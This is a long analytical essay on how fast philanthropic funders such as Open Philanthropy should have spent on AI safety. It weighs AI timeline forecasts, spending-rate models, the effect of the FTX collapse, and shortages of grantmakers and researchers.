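Even if the funders believed what Karnofsky wrote in 2016, a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years does not obviously justify spending quickly, though critics often assume it does because the event would be so enormous.

The table converts four beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive into the constant yearly chance that would produce them. Assuming a constant chance is a simplification, and it probably overstates the early risk in Cotra's forecasts, where transformative AI can't be built until enough computation becomes affordable.

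| Belief | Chance per year | Chance during a five-year delay | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016: 10% in 20 years | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| Cotra, 2020: median 30 years away | 2.3% | 11% | 37% |
| Cotra, 2022: median 18 years away | 3.8% | 18% | 54% |
| Future of Humanity Institute group, 2017: median 17 years away | 4.0% | 18% | 56% |

By Karnofsky's estimate, a donor who delayed a grant by five years ran about a 3% risk that transformative AI would arrive first. Some work also takes years to produce results. If a new researcher needs six years of training, a donor who waits five years to fund it gets no useful research until year 11. The chance that transformative AI arrives before then is about 6% by Karnofsky's estimate and 36% by the Future of Humanity Institute group's.

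If a catastrophe would be equally bad in 2030 and in 2060, its severity is a reason to spend more on AI in total, and less on other causes, but not by itself a reason to spend early.

What the money buys matters more. Imagine that a donor must either spend a dollar now or save it for 20 years, and that the saved dollar is worthless if AI comes first. Suppose also that the early dollar buys research that will be obsolete if AI comes late. With a 10% chance of early arrival, spending now is better only if the dollar would do more than nine times as much good in the early scenario as a saved dollar would do in the late one. But if the early dollar trains someone who is still working decades later, and so keeps 80% of its value in the late scenario, the required ratio drops from nine to 1.8. A field with almost no other funders could easily pass that test. (Formal spending models add investment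 returns and diminishing returns to this picture.)

A 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was a good reason to start early on work with long-lasting benefits, above all training researchers, but it didn't require funders to give away a large share of their fortune each year. The 2016 grants, mainly the one that launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI, fit that belief reasonably well.

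The inconsistency is harder to dismiss after 2021, because beliefs and spending moved in opposite directions. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI moved ten years closer in 2022, while Open Philanthropy's recorded AI safety grants fell from about $80 million in 2021 to $46 million in 2023. However, Open Philanthropy's assets had also dropped sharply, and Cotra's forecast was one researcher's view rather than the organisation's policy.

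### Why hindsight doesn't settle it

Several people in the thread judge these forecasts against the rapid progress since 2022. Ord and MacAskill think the 2017 estimates have held up well. The commenter titotal objects that it is too early to call the timelines bad, because AGI has not arrived.

Forecasters in late 2026 still disagree by more than a decade. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system, close to the Future of Humanity Institute group's median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives this century. It uses a stricter definition, which requires the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical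 occupation. The institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Cotra defines transformative AI by a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. Barnett's own median for AI that meets this standard is about 2045, and he still considers her original estimate of 2050 reasonable. AI could write most of the world's software and prove new theorems well before the world economy grew by 20% a year.

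One commenter proposed a test of whether Cotra's or Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate. He guessed that Cotra's 2020 forecast implied a date of about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself. He inferred a date between 2028 and 2030 for Yudkowsky, from a half-serious bet in 2017 and a remark after ChatGPT's release that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Given these dates, Yudkowsky would win if such an AI existed before 2037, which the commenter thought was about 55% likely. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison, saying he had told Cotra that neither of them knew the date and that hers was probably too late.

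A forecast with a median of 2050 gives some probability to 2030, so the arrival of transformative AI in 2030 would not refute it, though it would count in favour of people who had given that year a higher probability. It would also not settle whether Cotra's estimate was reasonable on the evidence available in 2020. The funders had to set their budgets on that evidence, which included a median forecast of 2034 from researchers they knew well.

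## How fast should a funder spend if AI may arrive soon?

Money that Good Ventures kept could earn a return and might later pay for better projects, but it would be worth little if transformative AI arrived first. Open Philanthropy discussed this trade-off publicly in 2015 and 2016, before it had given much to AI safety. Other researchers have since modelled it, and in most of their models the best spending rate is higher than the funders' rate, which outsiders estimated at 1–3% a year. The models' results range from almost nothing to 35% a year.

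### The 5% budget

In 2015 Open Philanthropy set a deliberately low budget for Good Ventures of 5% of its available capital per year. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) gives two reasons for this figure. US private foundations must pay out at least 5% a year, so anything less is slow by the standards of large foundations. The rule had little direct effect, since most of the money was still Moskovitz and Tuna's personal wealth. Five percent was also roughly the after-inflation return the couple could expect on their investments, so spending at that rate would keep their fortune about constant. Open Philanthropy planned to raise the share as it hired staff and got better at finding grants.

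A grant also had to do significantly more good than giving the same money to some of the poorest people in the world, as the charity GiveDirectly does. Open Philanthropy assumed that a dollar was worth about 100 times as much to those people as to an average American, so a grant that mainly helped Americans had to produce more than $100 of benefits for each dollar spent. It was more lenient with early grants in an unfamiliar field, which were made largely to learn. This bar was little help in judging AI grants. A reader asked in the comments how anyone could compare cash transfers with reducing the risk of global catastrophe, and guessed that the first grants in that area would be for learning.

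Open Philanthropy also didn't want Good Ventures to fill every funding gap it found. If other donors expected a billionaire to fund whatever they didn't, their gifts would only save him money, and they would have a reason to give elsewhere. For GiveWell's recommended charities that year, it suggested that Good Ventures give $44.4 million, half of the gap it thought Good Ventures and individual donors should share. The policy deliberately left some good projects short of money, but it is a weak justification for underfunding AI safety. GiveWell noted that other donors' incentives matter less where a project has no other likely supporters, and AI safety had very few in 2015.

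A year later, Karnofsky (2016) kept the 5% budget in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* and reported that giving was still well below it. He expected Open Philanthropy to finish investigating more than $100 million of grants in 2016, up from less than $20 million in 2015. If the budget applied to all of Moskovitz's wealth, which Forbes estimated at $8 billion in 2015, it would have allowed about $400 million.

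Karnofsky changed the bar for grants to the "last dollar", meaning the last money Good Ventures would give away. He imagined four ways in which that dollar might do five times as much good as a gift to GiveWell's top charities today, and gave each an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if the last dollar did no good otherwise, it would then do about 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much good on average as a gift to those charities today.

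One of the four possibilities was that an outstanding cause, such as AI risk, would come to need far more money. Karnofsky wrote that he had not yet seen many giving opportunities in AI, but that in several years transformative AI might look more clearly imminent and there might be billions of dollars' worth of useful work to fund. So his concern about AI was partly a reason to save. The calculation leaves out the chance that AI arrives before the money is spent, but including his own estimate of a 10% chance within 20 years would only reduce the 1.7 to about 1.5.

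Karnofsky called his view of the last dollar very tentative and admitted that he should have spent more of 2016 thinking about it. Even so, the two posts make it unlikely that a limited budget caused the slow start, since Open Philanthropy could have recommended several times as much in those years without reaching its budget. Either it had not found enough grants that met its bar, or it did not have the staff to look for them.

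### When does waiting a year pay?

A simple rule shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a dollar spent on AI safety today buys one unit of useful work. A donor who waits a year has 1 + r dollars, where r is the investment return, and each of them buys 1 + g units, where g is the yearly growth in what a dollar buys. But there is a chance h that AI arrives during the year and makes the saved money useless. Waiting is better only if

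(1 + r)(1 − h)(1 + g) > 1.

If the return is 7% and a dollar buys the same amount of work each year, so that g is zero, the left side is 1.04 when h is 3% and the donor should wait, but it falls to 0.96 when h is 10% and the donor should spend. The two options are equal when h is about 6.5%, which matches a median forecast of AI arriving in about ten years, if it has the same chance of arriving every year.

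The h in this rule should include more than disaster. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* mentions that saved money could become useless if humanity destroys itself or if people become so rich that philanthropy has little left to do. Advanced AI could cause either outcome.

The return is uncertain too. By Forbes's estimates, Moskovitz's wealth grew about 21% a year between 2015 and 2021. If a donor could count on that return, waiting would be better than spending now for any h below 17%. But by October 2022 the estimate had fallen to $8.2 billion, almost the same as in 2015. A donor whose fortune is mostly in one or two companies has a real chance of losing most of it, which the average return doesn't show.

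People disagree most about g. In a more recent dispute over whether donors should save for a period of very rapid AI progress, MacAskill has argued that a donor who waits could pay AI systems that fully replace human workers, which would make g large and positive. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* objects that people should spend while they still have some control over AI, and that giving now creates more funding opportunities one to five years later. The post adds that new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors learn from the results of early grants, so a year's delay loses more than a year of work. Delay can also be harmful if AI comes late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some of the work that matters most in that case, such as building up AI safety research in China,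 will probably take a long time and would suffer from being put off.

### Why not spend everything or nothing?

Taken literally, the rule implies that a donor should spend either everything or nothing. Because of diminishing returns, it is better to spread the money over several years. The first million dollars spent in a year goes to the best researchers available, and the hundredth million goes to much weaker projects.

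The table shows how much difference this makes. It assumes a 7% return, no change in what a dollar buys, and 23% more research from doubling a year's spending. The 23% figure is an estimate from the Cook and Corlouer model described below. The last column shows the spending rate, as a share of capital, that would produce the most research on average before AI arrives under these assumptions. The named beliefs are the ones converted earlier into constant yearly chances of AI arriving.

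| Belief | Chance per year that AI arrives | Value of keeping a dollar for a year | Best share to spend in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | 0.5% | 1.06 | 0% |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2.3% | 1.05 | 0.4% |
| Example | 3% | 1.04 | 1.4% |
| Cotra, 2022 | 3.8% | 1.03 | 2.6% |
| Future of Humanity Institute group, 2017 | 4.0% | 1.03 | 2.9% |
| Example | 10% | 0.96 | 11% |

Two of these results are surprising. With a median of 2034, the Future of Humanity Institute group's beliefs support spending only about 3% a year, close to the upper estimates of what funders spent on AI. At Karnofsky's 0.5%, the donor should put off all spending indefinitely, an absurd plan that comes from assuming the chance never changes. Someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely soon but likely eventually should save at first and spend more as it gets closer.

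A small, debatable change in one input can also change these shares a lot. Suppose there is an extra 2% chance each year that something else, such as a nuclear war, makes the money useless. The best share then rises from 0.4% to 3.2% for Cotra's 2020 forecast, and from 2.9% to 5.6% for the Future of Humanity Institute group. Under Cotra's forecast, a funder who spends 2% a year would go from spending too fast to spending too slowly.

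### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, built a slightly more complex model to check the intuition that shorter timelines should mean faster spending. In the model, donors have a single pot of money and decide once a decade how much to spend on AI safety research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough to make it safe. If they have funded enough by the time it arrives, everyone survives and the donors can use whatever money is left; otherwise, everyone dies. The best plan maximizes the expected benefit from the leftover money, counting extinction as zero.

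If the median date for AGI is about 2050, the figure from surveys of AI researchers, the donors' spending should peak at around 3% a year. If the median is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for the first 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't arrived. The best rate never exceeded 5% in the reported cases.

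The low ceiling on spending depends on how much leftover money is worth. In an earlier draft, Dickens assigned no value to money left after AGI, and the best plan was to spend much more of the money each decade, in some cases all of it. He dropped that version because donors who can spend on only one thing will obviously spend a lot on it. A commenter preferred the draft, arguing that donors could divide their capital into one pot for AI safety and another for everything else, and spend each at its own pace. That approach would suit Good Ventures if it had set aside a fixed sum for AI.

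Dickens thought donors concerned with the long-term future were probably spending too slowly. But he expected them to spend much faster as the field found more work to fund and their wealth became easier to sell.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer's model, published through the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2022, is much more detailed. It assumes that a single funder controls all the money meant for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research means technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems. Influence means some control over how other people develop AGI, for example through policy or personal connections.

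With Cook's best guesses for the inputs, the three stocks change over time like this:

- Money: dM/dt = rM − a − b
- Research: dR/dt = a^0.3 − 0.03R
- Influence: dI/dt = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The small exponents on a and b represent diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research or 15% more influence. Research loses 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date, while influence loses 25% because the companies that funders know may fall behind others. (The appendix has the wrong sign in the influence equation, but the text makes clear that influence decays.) The I^0.3 term represents the way that having influence makes it easier to gain more.

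The number c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook set it at 0.6 for 2022 and assumed it would eventually fall to 0.02, making influence fifty times as expensive as in 2015, as companies and other groups compete to shape AI. This makes g strongly negative for influence.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S:

S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

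A funder can only partly make up for a lack of one with more of the other. For example, excellent safety research does little good if no AI company uses it.

The chance that things go well if AGI arrives at a given moment is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. When preparedness is far below S₀, more work barely changes the chance of success. Near S₀, where success is as likely as failure, more work helps a lot. Well above S₀, success is almost certain and more work adds little. The number l sets how steep the curve is in the middle.

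The funder wants the largest possible value of

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt,

where p(t) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at each time t. The last factor reduces the weight of later years by about 2% a year, mainly for the chance that some other catastrophe comes first. U is therefore close to the overall probability that AGI goes well. A computer program looks for the spending plan that maximises it, though Cook and Corlouer warn that the program doesn't always find the best one.

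### From 5% to 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. The chance that things would go well if AGI arrived immediately is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the improvement in U over a funder who spends 4% a year forever, half on research and half on influence.

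| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 6% or 8% (5.85%) | 5%, 6.5% or 9% (1.55%) |

The hard case has several numbers because Cook and Corlouer's text contradicts itself. For a 2040 median, it gives 8% in one paragraph and 6% in the next. For a 2050 median, it gives 6.5%, about 5% and 9% in different places. If 6% and 9% were both right, a funder who expected AGI later should spend faster, which is the opposite of the pattern in the rest of the table. All of these figures are above 3%, their upper figure for what funders were spending, so the mistake doesn't change their main conclusion, but it is a reason not to trust the exact numbers.

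The improvements are small compared with the changes in spending. In the medium case with a 2040 median, tripling the spending rate from 4% a year improves the result by only 15%, because extra money in any one year buys less and less. In the hard case with a 2050 median, spending 9% instead of 4% improves it by less than 2%. Spending slowly does much harm only if AGI comes soon and the problem isn't too hard. The comparison also makes the actual funders look better than they were, since they spent less than 4%.

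For a funder who expected AGI around 2030, saving in case it came later was rarely the best plan. It was best only under a combination of conditions, for example if the chance of success was currently very low but a few decades of work could raise it sharply. In a follow-up, Cook estimated how much a funder would gain by correcting a mistaken timeline. A funder who was almost certain of a median around 2039, and then became almost certain of 2027, could improve U by about 40% by changing plans. The opposite correction would gain about 20%. Shifts in belief of less than ten percentage points made almost no difference. By these estimates, relying on the forecasts Yudkowsky attacked could have lowered U substantially if they were badly wrong, but modest revisions to them would not have justified a new budget.

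Cook and Corlouer assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI safety. Spending 3% of that a year would be $120 million, 12% would be $480 million and 35% would be $1.4 billion. The main funders' recorded grants totaled about $117 million in 2022. Someone who accepted the middle rate, 12%, would have wanted them to give about four times as much, and someone who expected AGI by 2030 and thought the problem hard would have wanted about twelve times as much.

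A rate of 12% isn't absurd for a philanthropist. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* considers around 10% a year a reasonable assumption for donors who recently became rich from AI companies, though it expects them to give faster than past donors did.

In late November 2022, Cook added a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible, rather than using his best guess for each. The best constant spending rate in this version was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. He ran few samples and called the results preliminary. This version is still the better guide for a funder, who doesn't know which row and column of the table applies. It supports a much milder criticism than the headline figure of 35% does.

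### What changed when FTX collapsed

The $4 billion figure was out of date within weeks. It was a share of the $32.3 billion that donors connected with effective altruism supposedly had: Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, Moskovitz's $8.2 billion and $7.1 billion belonging to others. Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022, and Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt the next month.

Without Bankman-Fried, the same share comes to about $1.9 billion, and 12% of that is $230 million a year instead of $480 million. The three main funders that survived gave about $85 million in 2022, or 4.5% of that $1.9 billion. This is within the 4–6% range from Cook's random version, so they were not clearly too slow by that standard, though they were still too slow by the middle case's 12%.

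Their spending rate then fell as Moskovitz's wealth recovered. Applying the same share to his and Tuna's later $20 billion and the other donors' $7.1 billion gives $3.4 billion for AI safety. Recorded grants in 2024 were about 2.4% of that, or about 5% using Open Philanthropy's broader count. These percentages are rough because Cook's 90% range for the starting sum was $1 billion to $15 billion.

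The collapse also undermined Cook's assumption that the money would grow 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. Cook based this on donors' total wealth, which had risen from about $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Without Bankman-Fried, the growth was only 6–7% a year. When Cook and Corlouer assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what funders were spending.

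The best spending rate is also lower for a funder that starts with less money, because it does better to save until it can reach the steep part of the success curve. A richer funder can get there quickly. In the model, halving the starting sum cut U by 31%, from 0.317 to 0.219. That loss is about twice the benefit of perfect timing in the middle case, so keeping the money safe mattered more than spending it on the ideal schedule.

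A donor can reduce that danger by diversifying concentrated holdings, as well as by giving faster. The chance of losing a fortune has the same effect as h in the break-even rule, because lost money can't be spent later.

### Can funders rely on the model?

Philip Trammell, who studies the timing of philanthropy, thought a model along these lines was largely on the right track for someone who controlled the whole AI safety budget. But he had only skimmed parts of it, and he warned that it had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

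One mistake concerns a "fire alarm", a short period in which everyone knows AGI is about to arrive and the funder can spend heavily. Cook lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 in that period to represent worse returns. But the effect depends on the units. If $500 million is entered as 500, the lower exponent gives 1.4 units of research instead of 6.5, so returns fall as he intended. If it is entered as 0.5 billion, the lower exponent gives 0.97 instead of 0.81, so returns seem to improve.

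Cook replied that his main results left out the fire alarm, and that he had used millions of dollars as his unit, so the effect went in the right direction anyway. Both points are correct, so this error doesn't affect the table above. The random version does include a fire alarm, but it uses the same exponent before and during the alarm, which should also avoid the problem. Cook later acknowledged that his treatment of the fire alarm was "subtly problematic" and that he had not recalculated the results. He still guessed that capital would probably not be useful later and that donors should give more aggressively.

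Trammell's other objection, in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), is that a donor has to consider how their spending affects what other donors do. If a patient donor pays for a project now, an impatient one may keep their money or spend it elsewhere, so the patient donor may do more good by waiting until the others have run out of money. Open Philanthropy had a related worry in 2015, when it declined to fill every funding gap.

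Cook conceded the point was fair but thought that AI safety donors, who share a goal, behave enough like one funder for the assumption to hold. The grant data mostly support him, at least for philanthropists. Open Philanthropy made more than three-quarters of the main funders' recorded grants in 2024, and before 2019 it was almost alone. A donor in that position can't expect others to spend first. The assumption is weaker for companies, governments and universities. Cook and Corlouer say that leaving out research others pay for is probably their model's biggest weakness, particularly if AGI is far away.

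One commenter doubted the model more fundamentally. He was tempted by the idea that donors could do 5–35% more good simply by lowering their funding bar, but he felt that lowering it so far would be a terrible idea, so the model must be wrong somewhere. When another reader suggested that the commenter expected much worse returns than those in the model, he realised that he expected very high spending to do harm, for example by giving effective altruists a reputation for wasting money. He also wondered whether funders had already paid for every project that seemed worthwhile.

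In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending more on research always produces at least a little more of it. If half of the budget goes to research, raising the total from $120 million to $1.4 billion a year roughly doubles the research produced each year. The model can't represent good proposals running out at, say, $150 million, after which extra money would achieve nothing, or weak projects damaging the field's reputation, in which case extra money would do harm. Cook and Corlouer knew that funders seemed short of good projects and of people to assess them. They thought grantmakers could ease both shortages over time by starting new projects and adding capacity, but the model doesn't include that option.

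When a reader asked Dickens what would happen if people were scarcer than money, he supposed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that recruiting and training could expand its capacity by 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. On those assumptions, the best plan was to have everyone work on expanding the field until 2050 and only then start research. That is too extreme to follow, since AGI might come sooner and people learn to do research by doing it. But a funder in a field short of people should spend early on training and new organisations, even while it has few research projects to pay for. The reader believed that Open Philanthropy spent as much as it could find good projects for, regardless of its timelines.

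## Were there too few people and projects to fund?

A funder can only follow a plan to spend 12% of its capital a year if it can find enough people worth paying. Defenders of the slow pace say funders couldn't find them. For most of the period before 2023, few people had the training to do AI safety research, and fewer still could lead a group. On this view, more money would mostly have raised the salaries of the same researchers or paid for weak work.

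Suppose a field has 100 capable researchers who each cost $200,000 a year. A funder that raises the budget from $20 million to $40 million can't train another 100 within a year, because training takes longer. It can pay everyone twice as much, or hire people it would otherwise have turned down. If only ten of the 100 can supervise, and each can supervise five beginners, the field can train only 50 people at a time, however large the budget.

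*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) gives a reason why a lower funding bar might not have helped either. Berger describes projects on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI, as very unequal, with some far above the bar and others far below it. If few projects are near the bar, lowering it a little adds little new work. But he also says that where Open Philanthropy has no clear data, it assumes that doubling the money in a field halves the value of the last dollar. Under that assumption, each additional dollar achieves less, but there is always more work to fund. He gives no figures to show which description fits AI better.

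The defence also mixes two shortages. A funder may lack people and organisations that could use its money well, or it may lack grantmakers, the staff who find and assess them. Either shortage keeps spending low, but a funder can try to hire more grantmakers.

### Too few grantmakers

In 2024 a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum called Open Philanthropy's plan to double its spending on catastrophic risks "wildly conservative" on AI. A staff member replied that the main reason for the low spending was "lack of staff capacity", since the organisation was finding fewer qualified candidates for its AI roles than it wanted. The staff member didn't mention a lack of good projects. The critic answered that staff could also give away more dollars per hour of work.

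According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of staff making them only doubled, so each person was handling about three and a half times as much money. He concluded that the organization had "hired too slowly" and had missed opportunities as interest in AI grew.

Technical AI safety was especially short of staff.

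| Period | Who worked on technical AI safety grants |
|---|---|
| First years | Daniel Dewey led the programme |
| By about 2019 | Dewey and Catherine Olsson |
| About 2020–21 | Nick Beckstead managed Dewey and Olsson, with half of Asya Bergal's time |
| Late 2021 to 2022 | No single leader; Karnofsky handled larger grants and Bergal smaller ones |
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | Ajeya Cotra |
| From October 2023 | Cotra and Max Nadeau |

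Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left in 2021. By October 2023, the AI governance team had five people and the team that recruits and trains newcomers had eight, but Cotra had only just gained her first colleague. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million of technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023, and thought that this could easily double with more staff.

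Her estimate for 2022 is well below the $45 million that Barnes's percentages imply for technical work other than evaluations. The two may have classified grants differently. If hers is right, technical funding doubled between 2022 and 2024, and the part outside benchmarks stayed roughly flat instead of shrinking.

Cotra also noted that $25 million was considerably more than Open Philanthropy had given to technical safety in any of the previous several years, even though it had more staff working on these grants between 2015 and 2021. A shortage of grantmakers can therefore explain slow spending after the 2021 departures much better than slow spending before them. Anyone defending the pace of spending from 2016 to 2020 has to rely mainly on a shortage of grantees.

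### Why it hired late

In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session that October about a hiring round that had grown to more than 20 posts, staff explained why they hadn't expanded their teams sooner. On the technical side, they said, the original grantmakers had left and most people with the right skills preferred to do research. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led AI governance grantmaking since about 2019, said his strategy kept changing and he didn't want to hire people into jobs that might soon disappear. He now considered this a mistake and wished he had begun expanding the team by 2021. He said his team was constantly turning down opportunities because nobody had time for them.

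Open Philanthropy's own standards and pay caused some of the difficulty in hiring. Eli Rose, from the team that recruits newcomers, said the team would often have hired nobody in past rounds without the best one to three candidates, and guessed that the bar had been somewhat too high. Open Philanthropy aimed to pay at the 75th percentile of a survey of large foundations, although some nonprofits paid technical safety researchers more. During the round, it moderately raised the advertised pay for its technical posts, which had by then attracted 53 applicants, about half as many as the governance posts.

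Higher pay would have cost little compared with the grants. If a second technical grantmaker had cost $500,000 a year in salary and overheads and had directed another $25 million in grants, the cost would have been 2% of those grants.

The more serious drawback of hiring grantmakers is that people who can judge technical research can often do it themselves, so each hire could mean one fewer researcher. Dewey and Olsson left for more direct work, and one participant in the session had heard leaders of other organisations complain that their best candidates kept joining Open Philanthropy. But only one person handled technical grants for most of 2023, so hiring a second would probably have been worthwhile even if it meant one fewer researcher.

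The shortage persisted after spending rose. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2026) expected his organisation to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI that year, but said most of the available capital was still unspent for lack of people to assess projects. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in the comments that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He asked why the larger funder couldn't use the same method if it does good.

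Muehlhauser replied that some organisations could use more money but not well enough to meet the bar, while others were in a queue. He also said that much of his staff's time would go into planning and finding founders, which takes far longer than answering applications. His answer is reasonable for 2026, but it is a weaker defence of Open Philanthropy's spending before 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had been running grant rounds since 2019, and Open Philanthropy could have tried something similar while it looked for permanent staff.

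### What staff found when they looked

The best direct evidence for a shortage of grantees is Favaloro's reply to Gooen that staff had looked for missed opportunities and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

Both "excellent" and "ready to start" matter here, because researchers have little reason to finish a detailed proposal when the main funder isn't inviting any. In 2023 Cotra had put off open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications, and she hadn't had time to get to know academics who might move into safety research. Even a field with plenty of capable people would then produce few finished proposals, so the shortage of grantmakers probably made the shortage of grantees look worse than it was. The public call that Favaloro's team opened in 2025 was a better test of how many projects there were to fund.

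For people trying to enter the field, the main shortage was of supervisors. McAleese reports that the summer 2023 round of MATS, a mentoring programme, received 460 applications and accepted about 60 people. He thought the programme cost less than $1 million, so neither money nor interest seemed to be the limit. Cotra also said that people able to mentor junior researchers were scarcer than junior researchers. This supports the defence for any single year, since a funder can't buy experienced mentors at short notice. But it leaves open how many mentors there could have been if funders had started training them earlier.

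### Could funders have created the missing grantees?

Critics reply that a rich funder with several years' notice can increase the supply of researchers, for example by funding university research groups. Open Philanthropy staff explained that a university usually pays a professor's salary, but the professor has to find money for each new student. A grant therefore lets the group grow. Some of the students later supervise others, so the number of people who could lead a group in 2022 depended partly on how many students began around 2016.

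Suppose a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year for five years, and a funder supports ten new students every year from 2016. The yearly cost rises from $1 million in the first year to $5 million in the fifth and then stays there, for a total of $25 million through 2022. By that year, 20 students have finished and another 50 are in training. Open Philanthropy could easily have afforded this under its 5% budget, but the program would have needed professors willing to supervise the students, and most of the benefit would have come after 2022.

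Open Philanthropy did a fair amount of this work before 2023:

- It gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $5.5 million in 2016 and $11 million in 2021, and ran a fellowship for doctoral students.
- It ran a request for proposals that Beckstead had started and Bergal took over after he left.
- It helped pay for the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to individuals who wanted to retrain or start research.
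- In October 2022 it granted $457,000 for a MATS programme in London. The next month it gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, both nonprofits.

These grants suggest that Open Philanthropy did more than wait for a field to appear. But its technical programme changed leaders and direction several times, and by 2023 Cotra had closed most of the old projects and described the programme as close to a fresh start. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to study or change careers, because new organisations with inexperienced founders had often caused complications. This policy may have prevented some bad grants, but the field was short of group leaders and needed new organisations where people could learn to lead.

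Berger estimates that the number of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year because more people were working on catastrophic risks. His estimate covers only the past few years and all such risks together. If the same rate had applied to AI since 2016, the $73 million of grants in 2022 would correspond to about $6.4 million of good projects in 2016, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave that year. This fits the defence, because one would expect the same result if Open Philanthropy was already funding nearly every good project it could find.

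But the growth rate depended on how many people the funders trained and recruited. If earlier investment had raised it from 50% to 70% a year, the field would have had about twice as many good projects by 2022. Berger notes that catastrophic risks had no large professional community to hire from because other funders had neglected them. Open Philanthropy had been the main AI safety funder since 2015, so it was better placed than anyone else to build that community.

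Early funding had limits. Cotra said most of her grants went to groups that didn't exist before 2021, or to research that hadn't been practical until the previous couple of years. Nobody could have funded that research in 2016, but a funder could have trained more people to be ready to do it once better AI models made it possible.

Coefficient Giving has since adopted much of the critics' approach. It now runs Project Tailwind, a search for founders to build institutions around neglected AI safety problems, and lukeprog reports strong success in finding people from outside the staff's networks to start large new projects. This shows that a funder can create grantees, but it is less clear whether the approach would have worked as well in 2018, because far fewer people then knew or cared about AI safety.

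Caution also slowed Open Philanthropy in areas that didn't need AI researchers. It had considered work on lead poisoning since 2019 and commissioned a report that came out in 2021. It then took another two and a half years to begin in earnest, making only three grants in the meantime. Berger wrote that each decision to wait had seemed reasonable by itself, but together they caused a "painfully long delay". This makes it more plausible that the organisation's habits, as well as the state of the field, caused some of the delay in AI safety.

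### The FTX Future Fund as a test

Another funder, the Future Fund, tried to spend quickly in 2022. It opened in February with a team of four led by Beckstead, who had run Open Philanthropy's technical grants until 2021. By August it had given roughly $32 million to AI safety, an annual rate of about $64 million, which was close to the $73 million Open Philanthropy gave in 2022.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 76 AI grants worth about $20 million in the fund's first four months. Sixty of them came through "regranting", which gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and usually approved them within 72 hours. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call for applications, and most of the regrants went to projects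 the staff wouldn't otherwise have known about. A tiny team could grant a lot of money by relying on other people's judgement, which weakens the excuse that Open Philanthropy had too few grantmakers.

The open call received over 1,700 applications, and the fund supported 69, or 4%. This is weak evidence that good AI projects were rare, because the call covered everything from pandemics to space governance and most applicants proposed work that wasn't focused on the fund's goals. Applications that closely matched its priorities did much better, though Beckstead and colleagues give no separate rate for AI. Reviewers initially judged that about 20% of applications deserved fairly close consideration, and funded 18% of those. About 280 applications therefore looked promising at first but got no funding. Some were probably weak on closer inspection, but the fund also found borderline cases very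 time-consuming to assess.

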